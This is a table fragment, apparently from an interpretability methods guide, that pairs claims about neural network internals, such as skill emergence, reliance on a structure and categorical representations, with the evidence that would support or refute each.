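| A structure helped a skill arrive | The dates match in several seeds, using a definition chosen in advance, and changing the structure during training moves the skill | The skill arrives at the usual time without the structure |
| The finished model relies on the structure | Patching or disabling it changes the answers more than the same treatment of random parts, on both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs | The answers stay the same even after researchers disable possible backups |
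| Models with the structure follow a certain rule | It predicts the behaviour of held-out runs better than the training settings or the most common outcome does | It adds nothing to those simpler predictions |
| Runs fall into classes | Many seeds of one recipe leave a gap on more than one measure, and runs in a class agree item by item | More seeds or longer training fill the gap |
| The model represents a property as a category | Inputs that vary by degrees produce a few distinct states, and replacing activations with category averages preserves the answers | Differences within a category change the answers |
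| A list of named features describes the model | The features recur when researchers retrain the tool, and rebuilding the activations from them preserves behaviour | An untrained network yields an equally convincing list |
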